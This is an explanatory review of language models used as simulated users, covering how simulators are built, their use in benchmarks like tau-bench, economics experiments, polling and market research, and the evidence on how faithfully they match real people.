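# Language Models as Simulated Users: Their Uses in Economics, AI Training and AI Evaluation, and How Faithful They Are

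## What a simulated user is and what it is used for

A user simulator is a language model that produces the human side of an interaction. It takes a description of a person and what that person wants, then writes what they might say, such as a customer's messages to a support desk or a respondent's answers to a survey. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) lists testing conversational systems, training them, and repeating studies first run on human subjects as three uses. In each case, the results apply to real people only to the extent that the simulated users behave like them. A simulator's fidelity is how closely its behavior matches that of real people on a stated measure, such as wording, decisions or test scores.

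Simulated users are older than language models. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, trace them to research on information retrieval in the 1970s and on dialogue systems a few decades later. Earlier simulators relied on hand-written rules or on statistics from one narrow task. With a language model, a researcher can create a new simulated user by describing a person and a task in a paragraph of English.

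### From a description to the next message

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the behaviour of real users as a probability distribution, $P(u_t \mid h_{t-1}, z)$, where $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the conversation before that message, and $z$ is whatever the researcher wants to fix about the user. A simulator is a model that approximates this distribution. People phrase the same request in many ways, so a simulator that always wrote the single most likely message would not meet the definition, even if each message looked natural.

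Usually $z$ holds a persona, an intent, or both. The persona describes the person. For example, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test of customer-service systems, includes two personas for people with phone trouble. One is a patient 41-year-old office administrator who can handle ordinary settings. The other is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and worries about the photos on the phone whenever a restart is mentioned. The intent is the person's goal, such as returning an order or getting the phone back online.

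Designers must decide how much detail to put in the intent. In early trials for *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that a simulator with no intent is impossible to steer towards a task, while one given every detail just repeats those details. They settled on a short statement of the overall goal and left the wording to the model. The simulator must also decide when to end the conversation. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing recommendation systems, includes a simulator that separately asks the model whether to stop before it writes each new message.

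A survey fits the same definition. The persona might be "You are a socialist", the conversation so far is the question, and the simulated person's only turn is the answer.

### Prompted and trained simulators

Given some text, a language model computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, and it generates text by drawing one piece after another. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next piece well across an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. The resulting base model can continue a text in almost any voice, including that of an annoyed customer.

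Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. One method is fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Naous and colleagues describe the resulting assistant as writing thorough, well-organised replies without ambiguity or grammatical errors. People seldom write to an assistant that way. They leave things out, put in only partial effort and refine their requests as they go.

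The easiest way to create a simulated user is to prompt a finished assistant to act like a user. This is called a prompted simulator. Prompted simulators need no data from real people, which helps to explain why they are the most common kind. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which the prompt tells the model to role-play a human user and avoid being too detailed. The drawback is that the model keeps habits from its post-training. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) lists some that researchers have reported, including flattery, a narrow range of wording and a persona that drifts during the conversation.

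A trained simulator is a model whose weights developers have adjusted so that it writes what real users write. Naous and colleagues trained a base model on real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Ordinary assistant training teaches a model to predict the assistant's turns, but they trained theirs to predict the person's. Each of the person's turns became a training example, with the person's intent and the earlier conversation as input, and the point where the person left became one more. About 344,000 conversations produced just over a million examples. The method requires such records, and the model learns the habits of the people in them.

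### One test from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service test for agents, which are assistants that can also use tools. Here the tools are functions that look things up in a shop's database or change it. The retail part has 500 invented customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The agent also receives a written policy. The simulator, a prompted GPT-4 in the original version, receives an instruction that is hidden from the agent and has no access to the agent's tool calls.

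In one run, the instruction described Yusuf Rossi, a detail-oriented customer who wants to exchange two items from a delivered order and settle everything in one go. Rossi wants to swap a mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat that works with Apple's home system for one that works with Google's. If no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured backlighting is available, Rossi will accept one with no backlight.

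The simulated user opened by mentioning "a couple of exchanges", and the agent asked for an email address. The instruction contained none, so the simulated user wrote that Rossi would rather not share it and offered a name and postcode, which the agent used to find the account. For the keyboard exchange, the agent looked up the order and the list of keyboards, found the preferred model out of stock, and offered two others. The simulated user chose the one without a backlight, as the instruction required, and confirmed, and the agent made the exchange.

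This was a mistake because the shop's policy allows only one exchange per order and requires the agent to list every item to be exchanged first. When the simulated user brought up the thermostat, the agent found the right replacement, asked for confirmation and tried a second exchange. The tool returned an error because the order no longer had the status "delivered". The agent then transferred the case to a human colleague, which ended the run. In a smoother run, the simulated user ends the conversation by writing a fixed stop signal.

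A program then compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The agent failed Rossi's task because the correct action was a single exchange covering both items, and the database showed an exchange of only the keyboard. Some tasks also require the agent's messages to contain certain facts, such as the amount of a refund. The score is one if everything matches and zero otherwise. No human or model has to judge the conversation, because Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction to allow only one correct final database, and they ran every retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguous ones. But the program checks only the final database and any required facts, so an agent that breaks the policy by processing a return without first getting the customer's consent can still pass.

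The agent broke the rule, but the simulated user contributed to the failure. It mentioned the keyboard first and the thermostat only later, although the instruction asked for everything in one go. The same agent might well have passed if the customer had named both items in the first message. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers do not know a shop's rules either, and that coping with such customers is the agent's job. That is a fair standard for agents, but the test accurately measures how often an agent will fail in a real shop only if real customers split up their requests about as often as the simulated user does.

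Later tests keep the same loop. *T1-Bench* (2026) pairs a simulated customer with a tool-using agent and fixed data, partly so other researchers can reproduce the results. Barres and colleagues gave the simulated user tools too, so it can switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone when the agent asks. They prompt the simulated user to reveal information gradually, avoid inventing anything missing from its instructions, and carry out one action at a time.

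### What economists need

Simulated people appeal to economists because they allow experiments to be tested cheaply before real participants are recruited. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) propose using simulations to explore different wordings and conditions and to plan the sample size, then confirming the findings with real participants. They apply this to a 1986 survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. The original respondents judged only that increase, while the simulated version covered four increases and six political outlooks. Horton and colleagues report that all their experiments ran in minutes and cost a trivial amount.

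This use requires the simulator to get effects right. An effect here is a contrast between the levels in two groups. A level is the share of one group that gives a particular answer, such as the share of people shown a $20 price who call it unfair. The contrast is the difference between that share and the share among people shown a $100 price. A simulator that overstates disapproval by the same amount at every price gets the levels wrong but the contrast right, and an economist who only wants to know whether bigger increases anger more people could still use it. Sample-size planning is more demanding because it depends on how large the contrast is and how much the answers vary. A shop that wants to know how many customers it will offend needs the correct level.

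### What training needs

Training a conversational assistant with reinforcement learning requires many conversations, and the assistant's replies shape how each one continues. A fixed archive cannot supply these conversations because the people in it were answering a different assistant. Suh and colleagues give three reasons for using a simulator: it scales, it costs little, and it spares real people from dealing with an undertrained model.

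In their set-up, for example, the simulator receives an intent and writes an opening message, the assistant replies, and the two alternate for at most five exchanges. Two other language models, acting as judges, then score the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the average becomes the assistant's reward. The judges see the intent but the assistant does not, so it can earn a high score only by working out from the messages what the user wants.

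The simulator therefore determines what the assistant practises on. If simulated users are all clear and agreeable, the assistant gets little practice with people who are neither. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups user simulators with models that predict the webpage after a click or the output after a command, since each predicts what an agent will face next.

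Researchers do not fully agree on what makes a simulator good for this purpose. Bernard and Balog say that it should act as real users would in the same situation. Suh and colleagues propose judging it by how well an assistant trained on it performs with people. The second standard is closer to what a developer wants, but it takes much more work to apply, because developers have to train an assistant on each simulator they compare and then test each assistant with people. A simulator could fail the first standard and still pass the second if it differs from people only in ways that teach the assistant nothing harmful. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) adds that developers can make do with a simulator they cannot interpret when producing training data, but testers need to understand why a score came out as it did.

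### What testing needs

Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that tests on live users are expensive and expose real people to an unvalidated system. Old conversation logs are safer, but they rarely contain the unusual cases testers most want, such as a traveller who forgets a passport number halfway through a booking. A simulator can produce such cases on demand, as often as the tester likes. In 2024, a retail task in τ-bench cost about $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated user. A year later, Barres and colleagues could run all 279 tasks in their benchmark once for about $40.

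Simulated conversations are easy to repeat, so researchers can measure an agent's consistency as well as its average success. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which they average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in six runs out of eight scores 75% for one attempt and 21% for four. In their experiments, they set the agent to always favour its most likely reply but let the simulator's wording vary at random, so much of the variation between runs began with the simulated user. Pass^k therefore measures how well an agent handles the variety that the simulator produces, and real customers may vary more, or differently.

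Some simulators also rate the agent after the conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which reran τ-bench with people in the customer's place, treats this rating as a separate task from writing the user's messages. A model could do one well and the other badly.

A simulator used for testing has to score agents accurately, or at least rank them correctly, and Bernard and Balog use invented numbers to show that it can do the second while failing badly at the first. In their example, two agents succeed with real users 10% and 20% of the time. One simulator estimates these rates at 5% and 80%, another at 15% and 25%. A team that only has to pick the better agent could use either simulator, but the first would badly mislead a team deciding whether that agent is ready for customers. Bernard and Balog therefore ask that the gap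 between simulated and real success rates stay below a tolerance that the tester sets according to the stakes.

A simulator also has to match real users when the agent changes, since testing a new agent is usually the point. Tennenholtz and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. A shop's old agent recommended one of two items at random. One item sells 80% of the time when recommended and the other 20%, so half the shoppers bought something. A developer labels each logged conversation by how it ended and trains a simulator to act out a given label. The shop then brings in a new agent that always recommends the better-selling item. Real shoppers would now buy 80% of the time, but simulated shoppers still buy 50% of the time because half of them are assigned the label "buys" before the agent recommends anything. One remedy is to specify only traits the user has before the conversation,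 such as a short temper, and let the outcome depend on what the agent does.

A simulator that works well for training may not work well for testing. Bernard and Balog ranked simulators on how closely their behaviour matched a reference group of users, which matters for training, and separately on how closely they reproduced an agent's success rate, which matters for testing. In six of ten comparisons the two rankings ran in opposite directions. The evidence is thin because these were simple statistical simulators with two possible actions, each comparison involved only four of them, and Bernard and Balog chose the formula that determined which conversations counted as successes. The results don't show how often the two aims conflict for language models, but a developer whose simulator has worked well in training still has to check its scores before testing with it.

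## Why simulated users were checked less than the systems they test

Papers that compare simulated users with people often say that few others have done so. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls direct comparisons scarce and describes its own as the first systematic one in its area. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier work on agent benchmarks overlooked validation against real people. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, late 2026) still calls the quality of simulators underexplored. All three base the claim on a reading of related work, not a count of papers. The published record supports a narrower claim, that researchers developed ways to check simulated users in the 2000s but τ-bench and its successor did not use them.

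### Simulated users before language models

In the early 2000s, simulated users mostly talked to spoken booking systems, and most of them produced dialogue acts rather than sentences. A dialogue act is a label, such as "provide destination city", with a value, such as Boston. The simplest simulator, the bigram model, drew the user's next act $a_u$ from the distribution $P(a_u \mid a_s)$, where $a_s$ is the system's last act. It ignored everything earlier in the conversation, so its replies often made no sense in context. Later simulators added an explicit goal to keep the simulated user consistent.

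The complaint about neglect is at least this old. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young (2005), in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, noted that researchers had evaluated few of these simulators on real data. The designer of one had picked every probability by hand, using common sense. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young put this down partly to the lack of a suitable method, and proposed one. They took 697 recorded conversations between people and four travel-booking systems and trained three simulators on nine tenths of them. They then fed each simulator the system's turns from the remaining tenth and compared its acts with the real caller's:

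$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correctly predicted acts}}{\text{all simulated acts}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correctly predicted acts}}{\text{all real acts}}$$

Suppose the system asks where a caller wants to go, and the real caller gives a city and a date. A simulated caller who gives only the city scores 100% on precision and 50% on recall. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) puts some of the better simulators at around 35% on both measures and the bigram model at 20%. Both measures penalise any reply that the real caller did not give, even a sensible one. The 2005 study therefore also compared whole sets of conversations on length, style and success rate, and these simple statistics were enough to tell the simulated conversations from the real ones.

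Other researchers studied whether a simulator's flaws spoil the systems trained on it. Developers usually trained and tested a booking system on the same simulator. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) observed that developers rarely then tried the system with real users. They trained systems on each of three simulators and tested every system on all three. Systems trained on a poor simulator did well on that simulator but failed on better ones. Even the more successful systems had learned to ask for the departure city, destination, date, time, airline and seat all at once. The simulated callers answered such questions in full, because none of the simulators had a good model of how cooperative people are. The tests included no real callers, so they didn't measure how much this flaw would matter in use.

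By 2012 there were plenty of measures and no agreement on which to use. Pietquin and Hastie (2012), in *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, compared 13 of them against eight desirable properties, a subject they had already covered for an EU-funded project in *Metrics for the evaluation of user simulations* (2010). No measure had all eight properties, and only five could help predict how a system would perform with real users. One of the five, which Williams proposed in 2008, starts by giving every conversation a score. Let $F_0(x)$ be the share of real conversations that score below $x$, with ties counting half, and $F_1(x)$ the same share for simulated ones. Over the $N_0$ real scores $x_i$, the measure is

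$$D = \sqrt{\frac{12N_0}{4N_0^2-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N_0}\bigl(F_0(x_i)-F_1(x_i)\bigr)^2}$$

The measure equals 0 when the two sets of scores match and 1 when the simulated scores are all higher or all lower than every real score. The formula uses only the scores, so a simulator can do well on it with conversations that no person would have. Still, testers most need to know how closely simulated scores match real ones, and this measure was available 16 years before τ-bench.

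### What the benchmark makers checked

Yao and colleagues describe the messages of τ-bench's simulated customers as realistic and "natural-sounding", but they did not compare them with messages from real customers. In their paper's checklist, they marked the questions about human participants as not applicable. Their main check after building the test was to run a GPT-4o agent once on each of the 115 retail tasks and examine the 40 runs that failed. They traced four failures to typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instruction, which they then fixed, and attributed the other 36 to the agent.

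A review of failures cannot catch a simulated customer who makes a task too easy. Its findings also depend on how the reviewer assigns blame. Yao and colleagues give two examples of agent error: Rossi's botched exchange, and a case in which the agent recommended the wrong lamp and the simulated customer accepted it without checking its features. They acknowledge that the simulator's limited reasoning may contribute to cases like the second, and defend that limitation on the same grounds as Rossi's piecemeal requests. But τ-bench contains no data on how many real customers would accept the wrong lamp.

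Barres and colleagues checked the simulator in τ²-bench more closely. They cite Pietquin and Hastie's survey but use none of its measures. Two annotators reviewed each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. For every customer turn, the annotators judged whether it followed the general guidelines and the task's instruction, used any tools correctly, and continued the conversation naturally and consistently. They labeled an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete and benign otherwise.

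| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

In the airline conversations, the simulated customer's most common errors were breaking a turn-taking rule (19 errors), inventing or misstating a detail (15) and leaving out something the instruction required (11). In one critical retail error, the simulated customer confirmed a change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the change. In all eight telecom errors, the simulated user also acted too early, signalling a transfer to a human colleague before the agent had made the transfer.

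A critical error by the simulator counts against the agent. In the main test, GPT-4.1 passed 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks. If the annotated conversations are typical, the simulator could be responsible for up to 12 of the 26 percentage points lost in retail and 13 of the 44 lost in airline. Yao and colleagues had attributed only one in ten failures to the user's side, though the two reviews used different models and methods.

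These counts mostly measure whether the simulated user followed its instructions. A simulated user that did two things at once when the agent asked would have broken the rule about one action at a time, even though a real customer might do the same. The annotators also judged naturalness, but they had no conversations with real customers for comparison. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the simulated phone, which limits what the user can do. Those limits make the user more predictable, which is useful in a benchmark, but they don't show that it behaves more like a real customer.

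### Why they went no further

Benchmarks are built to rank agents, and the simulator is part of the test setup. Yao and colleagues tested 12 models as agents and had one version of GPT-4 play every customer. If a flaw in the simulator hurts all agents equally, it doesn't change the ranking, and replacing the simulator would make old scores hard to compare with new ones. Benchmark makers therefore have little incentive to re-examine it. They compete on other features, judging by *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which compares 12 benchmarks on ten features, including the number of tools, domains and turns. None of the ten covers whether anyone checked the simulated users against people.

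The assumption that flaws cancel out is doubtful. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on retail tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. That 8.9-point difference is larger than the 3.5 points between the two best retail agents in the original τ-bench results. The experiment tested only one agent, so it could not show whether changing the simulator would change how agents rank, but it is a good reason not to compare scores obtained with different simulators.

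Researchers most readily cite cost as the reason, and the figures support them. A full run of τ²-bench cost about $40. For their comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues had to recruit roughly 340 participants, each doing four tasks in an expected 35 to 40 minutes. That took about 200 hours of people's time and covered only 18 of the 115 retail tasks, with a single agent. Wang and colleagues had 146 participants for two to three hours each. Repeating such studies for every new model on a leaderboard would be impractical. But cost doesn't justify skipping a small check when a benchmark first comes out. Barres and colleagues were able to have two annotators read 200 conversations, and a few dozen people working through a few tasks would have revealed more about whether the simulated customers were realistic.

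Privacy is harder to assess. Wang and colleagues mention it as a reason to simulate users, since simulation reduces the need for sensitive data. The 2005 study was possible because researchers had a shared set of recordings from a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Today companies hold most of the comparable records. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, who work at or with the AI evaluation company Arena, analysed 442,516 real sessions and offer 351 to other researchers. Naous and colleagues trained their simulator on one of several large public collections, but these contain general conversations with a chatbot. Someone testing retail agents needs records of customers dealing with a shop that has its own policy and database.

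Simulated users were probably also checked less because they had become fluent, although the evidence is indirect. In 2005, researchers had to use statistics because nobody could judge whether a string of labels like "provide destination city" sounded like a person. A language model, by contrast, writes messages that pass a casual reading. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues point out that a simulated user can sound natural while approving broken work, and a reader who looks only at the user's messages would miss that.

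Researchers also expected better models to fix the flaws in simulated users. Yao and colleagues attribute the realism of their simulated customers to advances in language models, and the weaknesses they list are in reasoning, calculation, memory and following instructions. A stronger model should improve on all of these, but it will not necessarily behave more like a customer. Later comparisons with real conversations found that models that are better assistants can be worse at simulating users.

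The first two explanations have the most support. The fixed simulator explains why makers felt little pressure to check it, and cost explains why outsiders seldom checked it for them. The other explanations are plausible, but no study has tested them.

### How far the newer studies have changed this

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues call the subject underexplored but cite about ten evaluations of simulators from 2025 and 2026. Two of these, ARGUS and UserProxyBench, test whether simulated users follow their instructions or scenarios, much as Barres and colleagues did, rather than compare them with people. Others use evidence from people, including Seshadri and colleagues' rerun of τ-bench tasks and CUE, which tests whether simulated users reproduce the successes and failures of real interactions.

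There is a related imbalance in what researchers have built. Li and colleagues' map of models that predict what an agent will face next includes, by a rough tally, about 11 works on users and dialogue and more than twice as many on websites, code and other software. The map doesn't show how much of this work anyone has validated.

Claims that this subject has been neglected are therefore true only of certain periods and settings. Wang and colleagues' claim to be first can hold only for language models in the kind of conversation they studied, since Schatzmann, Georgila and Young had compared simulated and real travel bookings 20 years earlier. Seshadri and colleagues cite several earlier comparisons in tutoring, planning and online shopping. They found no test of whether an agent's benchmark score holds up with real users, which was a fair complaint in the case of τ-bench. By the end of 2026,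 "underexplored" describes particular settings better than the whole subject.

Coding is one of them. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues describe SWE-Together, which reconstructs developers' recorded sessions, and SWE-DIVE, which turns existing coding tests into conversations with a simulated user. Their own study tests six simulators on 351 sessions in which people built things such as web apps, games and automated workflows. This is progress, but it relies on replays. The simulator receives a profile of the original user, starts from that user's first message and then works with a new agent. Once the new agent acts differently from the original one, the record no longer shows what the person would have said next.

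The problem is worse for long-running work. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues use two sets of sessions, one of which consists of longer projects with a median of 26 user messages. To compare a simulator with people directly, researchers would need participants to work through whole projects with the same agents. The tests are also getting longer. *τ-Emotion-Bench* reports that its own conversations run to as many as 164 turns and τ-bench's to 30 to 50, so human comparisons will take more time.

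The list, as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues describe it, includes no clinical conversations. Medical researchers may publish such comparisons elsewhere, so this is weak evidence that none exist. But studies of people returning products such as keyboards offer little reassurance to a developer testing a medical assistant on simulated patients.

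## Simulated people compared with published experiments and surveys

Economists and pollsters can check simulated people more easily than the makers of agent benchmarks can, because decades of experiments and surveys already record what real people answered. A researcher can ask a language model an old question, usually with a persona attached, and compare its answers with the published ones. Researchers call a set of answers produced this way a silicon sample. How well a silicon sample matches the human answers depends heavily on whether the target is the average answer, the ranking of several products, the gap between two groups or one particular person's answer.

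### Homo silicus

Horton and colleagues make the case for using these samples in economics. Economists have long reasoned with *Homo economicus*, an imaginary rational person. They assign this person money, information and preferences, then work out mathematically what that person would do. Horton and colleagues propose using a language model the same way and call the result *Homo silicus*. The economist assigns these attributes in the prompt, then runs the model to see what it does.

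They give two reasons to expect some resemblance to people. First, the text that models learn from is full of people haggling, complaining about prices and weighing job offers, and it contains information about behaviour that nobody has turned into theory. It also includes most published social science. Second, post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, so an economist can tell it to care only about fairness and expect it to do so. Naous and colleagues found that post-training makes models write less like users, but this is compatible with the second reason if the task is to choose between two options, where writing style hardly matters.

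Horton and colleagues compare the method to economic theory, which also produces ideas that someone then has to test. They do not treat the answers as evidence about people. The method is more flexible than an equation, because a formula fitted to two-player games does not apply to three players, while a prompt can be rewritten to cover them. They also note that trained social scientists forecast the results of experiments poorly, so a simulation could be useful without being very accurate. All three researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs such simulations.

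### Dividing money, step by step

In 2002 the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published experiments in which people divided money. In the simplest ones, called dictator games, one player alone decides what both receive. The decider might choose between "Left", which gives the other player 400 and the decider 600, and "Right", which gives the other player 700 and the decider 300. Horton and colleagues used six of these games.

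Four models first played the games with no persona. Their choices were far from those of the human players and differed between models. Llama 3 70B leaned towards keeping the money, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek leaned towards the largest total. The models then played as three personas. One cared only about fairness between the players, one only about the total payoff and one only about its own payoff. Each persona played each game 100 times, with the model set to vary its answers at random. With few exceptions, the models chose as the persona implied.

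No single persona behaves like a human population, so Horton and colleagues looked for the best mixture. Let $v_E$, $v_I$ and $v_S$ list how often the efficient, fair-minded and selfish personas chose Left in each of the six games, and let $v_H$ list the human shares, which were 52%, 67%, 27%, 100%, 78% and 68%. They chose the weights that minimise

$$\lVert w_E v_E + w_I v_I + w_S v_S - v_H \rVert^2, \qquad w_E + w_I + w_S = 1, \quad w_E, w_I, w_S \ge 0.$$

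The best mixture for GPT-4o was 37% efficient, 10% fair-minded and 53% selfish. The best mixtures for the other three models contained no fair-minded players.

The main test used a different set of games from the same 2002 paper, in which the first player either accepts a fixed division or lets the second player choose between two others. Horton and colleagues drew 100 simulated players for each model according to the weights and compared their choices with the human players' choices. The mean squared error was 0.094, against 0.182 for the models without personas.

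Halving the error on games that played no part in the fitting is a real improvement. But the square roots of those figures are 0.31 and 0.43, so a typical prediction was still off by about 31 percentage points. Guessing 50% in all six original games would have given an error of 27 points on the same measure. The later games may be harder to guess, but an error of 31 points is still too large for an economist who needs to know what share of people will choose an option.

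Simulated people reproduce the direction of an effect better than its size. Horton and colleagues also used language models to rerun a 1988 experiment in which people divided a safety budget between cars and highways and tended to favour whichever division the researchers presented as the status quo. All five models they tried had the same bias. Presenting a division as the status quo multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 2.5 for GPT-4 but only about 1.4 for GPT-4o. A researcher planning a study around one of those figures couldn't tell from the simulation which is closer to the effect in people.

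### Polls

An early comparison with survey data looked promising. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate 11 social and political groups on a scale from cold to warm. Its average ratings were close to the 2016 to 2020 averages in the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey.

Simulated respondents did worse in later tests, which covered more questions. In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, a major American polling organization, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), an experiment on whether simulated respondents could duplicate high-quality polls. Smith and colleagues concluded that they estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

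*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, suggests that simulated voters are less accurate on newer or less prominent questions. They came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, but the error reached 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Morris, Leff and Enns write for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated ones.

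When Morris and colleagues increased their silicon sample from 500 simulated people to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a random sample of real people, the same increase would cut the standard error from about 2.2 points to 0.7 on a question that splits people evenly. The error that remains in the silicon sample comes from the model, so adding more simulated respondents won't remove it. A company that bases its margin of error on 5,000 simulated respondents is therefore reporting the wrong uncertainty.

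### Ranking products

Market researchers often need less from simulated people than pollsters do. A company with several ideas for a new toothpaste, for example, may only want to know which to develop. The consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive tested simulated consumers on this task. They used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had said how likely they were to buy personal care products. The study's best-known result is a score of 90%.

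According to the overview *Synthetic respondents*, on Willem Sleegers's website, simulated consumers reached 90% of human test-retest reliability in ranking products. Test-retest reliability is how closely human results agree when researchers repeat the measurement, so the figure doesn't mean that the simulation predicted 90% of people's answers. If two rounds of human ratings have a correlation of 0.80, a simulation that scores 90% has a correlation of 0.72 with the human ratings. Dividing by human reliability is reasonable because a simulation can't be expected to agree with people better than people agree with themselves.

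As with the snow shovels, a simulator can get the comparison right and the levels wrong. According to the same overview, the simulated answers varied too little to measure absolute levels, and in a separate 2025 study by Kaiser and colleagues, models approximated consumers' rankings but were too positive. The 90% result is therefore good for choosing which ideas to take further, but little help in deciding how many tubes to make. Because the comparison is between products, the amount of evidence is also closer to 57 cases than to 9,300.

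In *Consistently Wrong*, a 2026 post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr report the results of running the same survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They recruited three samples of people through the site Prolific and generated 21 samples of simulated respondents with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, for a total of 11,648 observations on 123 variables.

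They first asked how often a sample's results held up from one wave to the next. The answer depended on how they generated the respondents:

| Method | Average consistency pass rate |
|---|---|
| One prompt produces a whole batch of respondents | 0.59 |
| The model builds respondents one after another | 0.75 |
| The model first creates varied personas, then expands them into a larger sample | 0.86 |
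| Real people | 0.87 |

The last of the three simulation methods is as repeatable as surveying people. But average alignment with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions, and the more elaborate methods improved alignment much less than they improved repeatability. A market researcher therefore can't confirm that a silicon sample matches human answers by running it again. The study covered one product category and recruited people from one site, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

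### Digital twins

One plausible cause of these failures is that a persona such as "a 45-year-old teacher from Ohio" contains too little information. A digital twin is a simulated person built from much more detailed data about one real person, such as an interview transcript or several hundred survey answers. Researchers can then compare the twin with that person.

The result that drew most attention to the idea came from interview-based twins of more than 1,000 people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites their relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a large American study of attitudes. Relative accuracy is again the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, a score of 85% would mean that the twins were right 68% of the time.

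A larger test was much less encouraging. According to *Synthetic respondents*, Peng and colleagues compared twins with their human originals in 19 preregistered studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20, so on a typical outcome the twin's answer accounts for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation between people.

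The two figures are compatible because a twin can score high on accuracy by giving the most common answer, which does not raise its correlation. Suppose 70% of people say yes to a question, and people repeat their own answer 80% of the time. A twin that says yes for everybody is right 70% of the time, so its relative accuracy is 88% (70% divided by 80%), yet it contains no information about any individual. High accuracy may be enough for someone who wants to know how a whole population will answer, but a twin is meant to represent a particular person, and the correlation of 0.20 is the better measure of that.

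Later tests have not overturned this result. Pew's simulated respondents in 2026 were also digital twins. In the same month, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reported on a new study in which twins again failed to replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

Building good twins also takes a lot of data from each person. For one public data set made for this purpose, 2,058 Americans spent an average of 2.4 hours each answering more than 500 questions. A firm that wants twins of its customers is more likely to have loyalty-card records and old questionnaires. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) therefore builds twins from existing panel data instead of new interviews. Gallup is instead creating its agents by interviewing members of its randomly recruited American panel in depth. It says it wants to learn whether AI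 can help deepen, but not replace, its understanding of how people think and behave.

### Answers the model may have read

A model may match a famous experiment because the paper was in its training data. Horton and colleagues acknowledge this risk and tested for it with the snow-shovel question, in which about 82% of the original respondents had called the price rise unfair or very unfair. They translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten versions with other products and occasions, such as a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday. They also had it write ten "adversarial" versions, designed to make the same personas answer differently. Left-leaning personas did not rate price rises as fairer than right-leaning ones did in any of these versions, although in the translations liberal personas were slightly more tolerant than moderates.

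These checks make it unlikely that the model was repeating one memorized answer. They can't rule out that it drew more broadly on the many articles in its training text about what socialists and libertarians think of markets. There were also no human answers to the new versions to compare with the model's. The checks therefore show that the simulated result is stable, but Jahn and colleagues found that a stable result can still be wrong.

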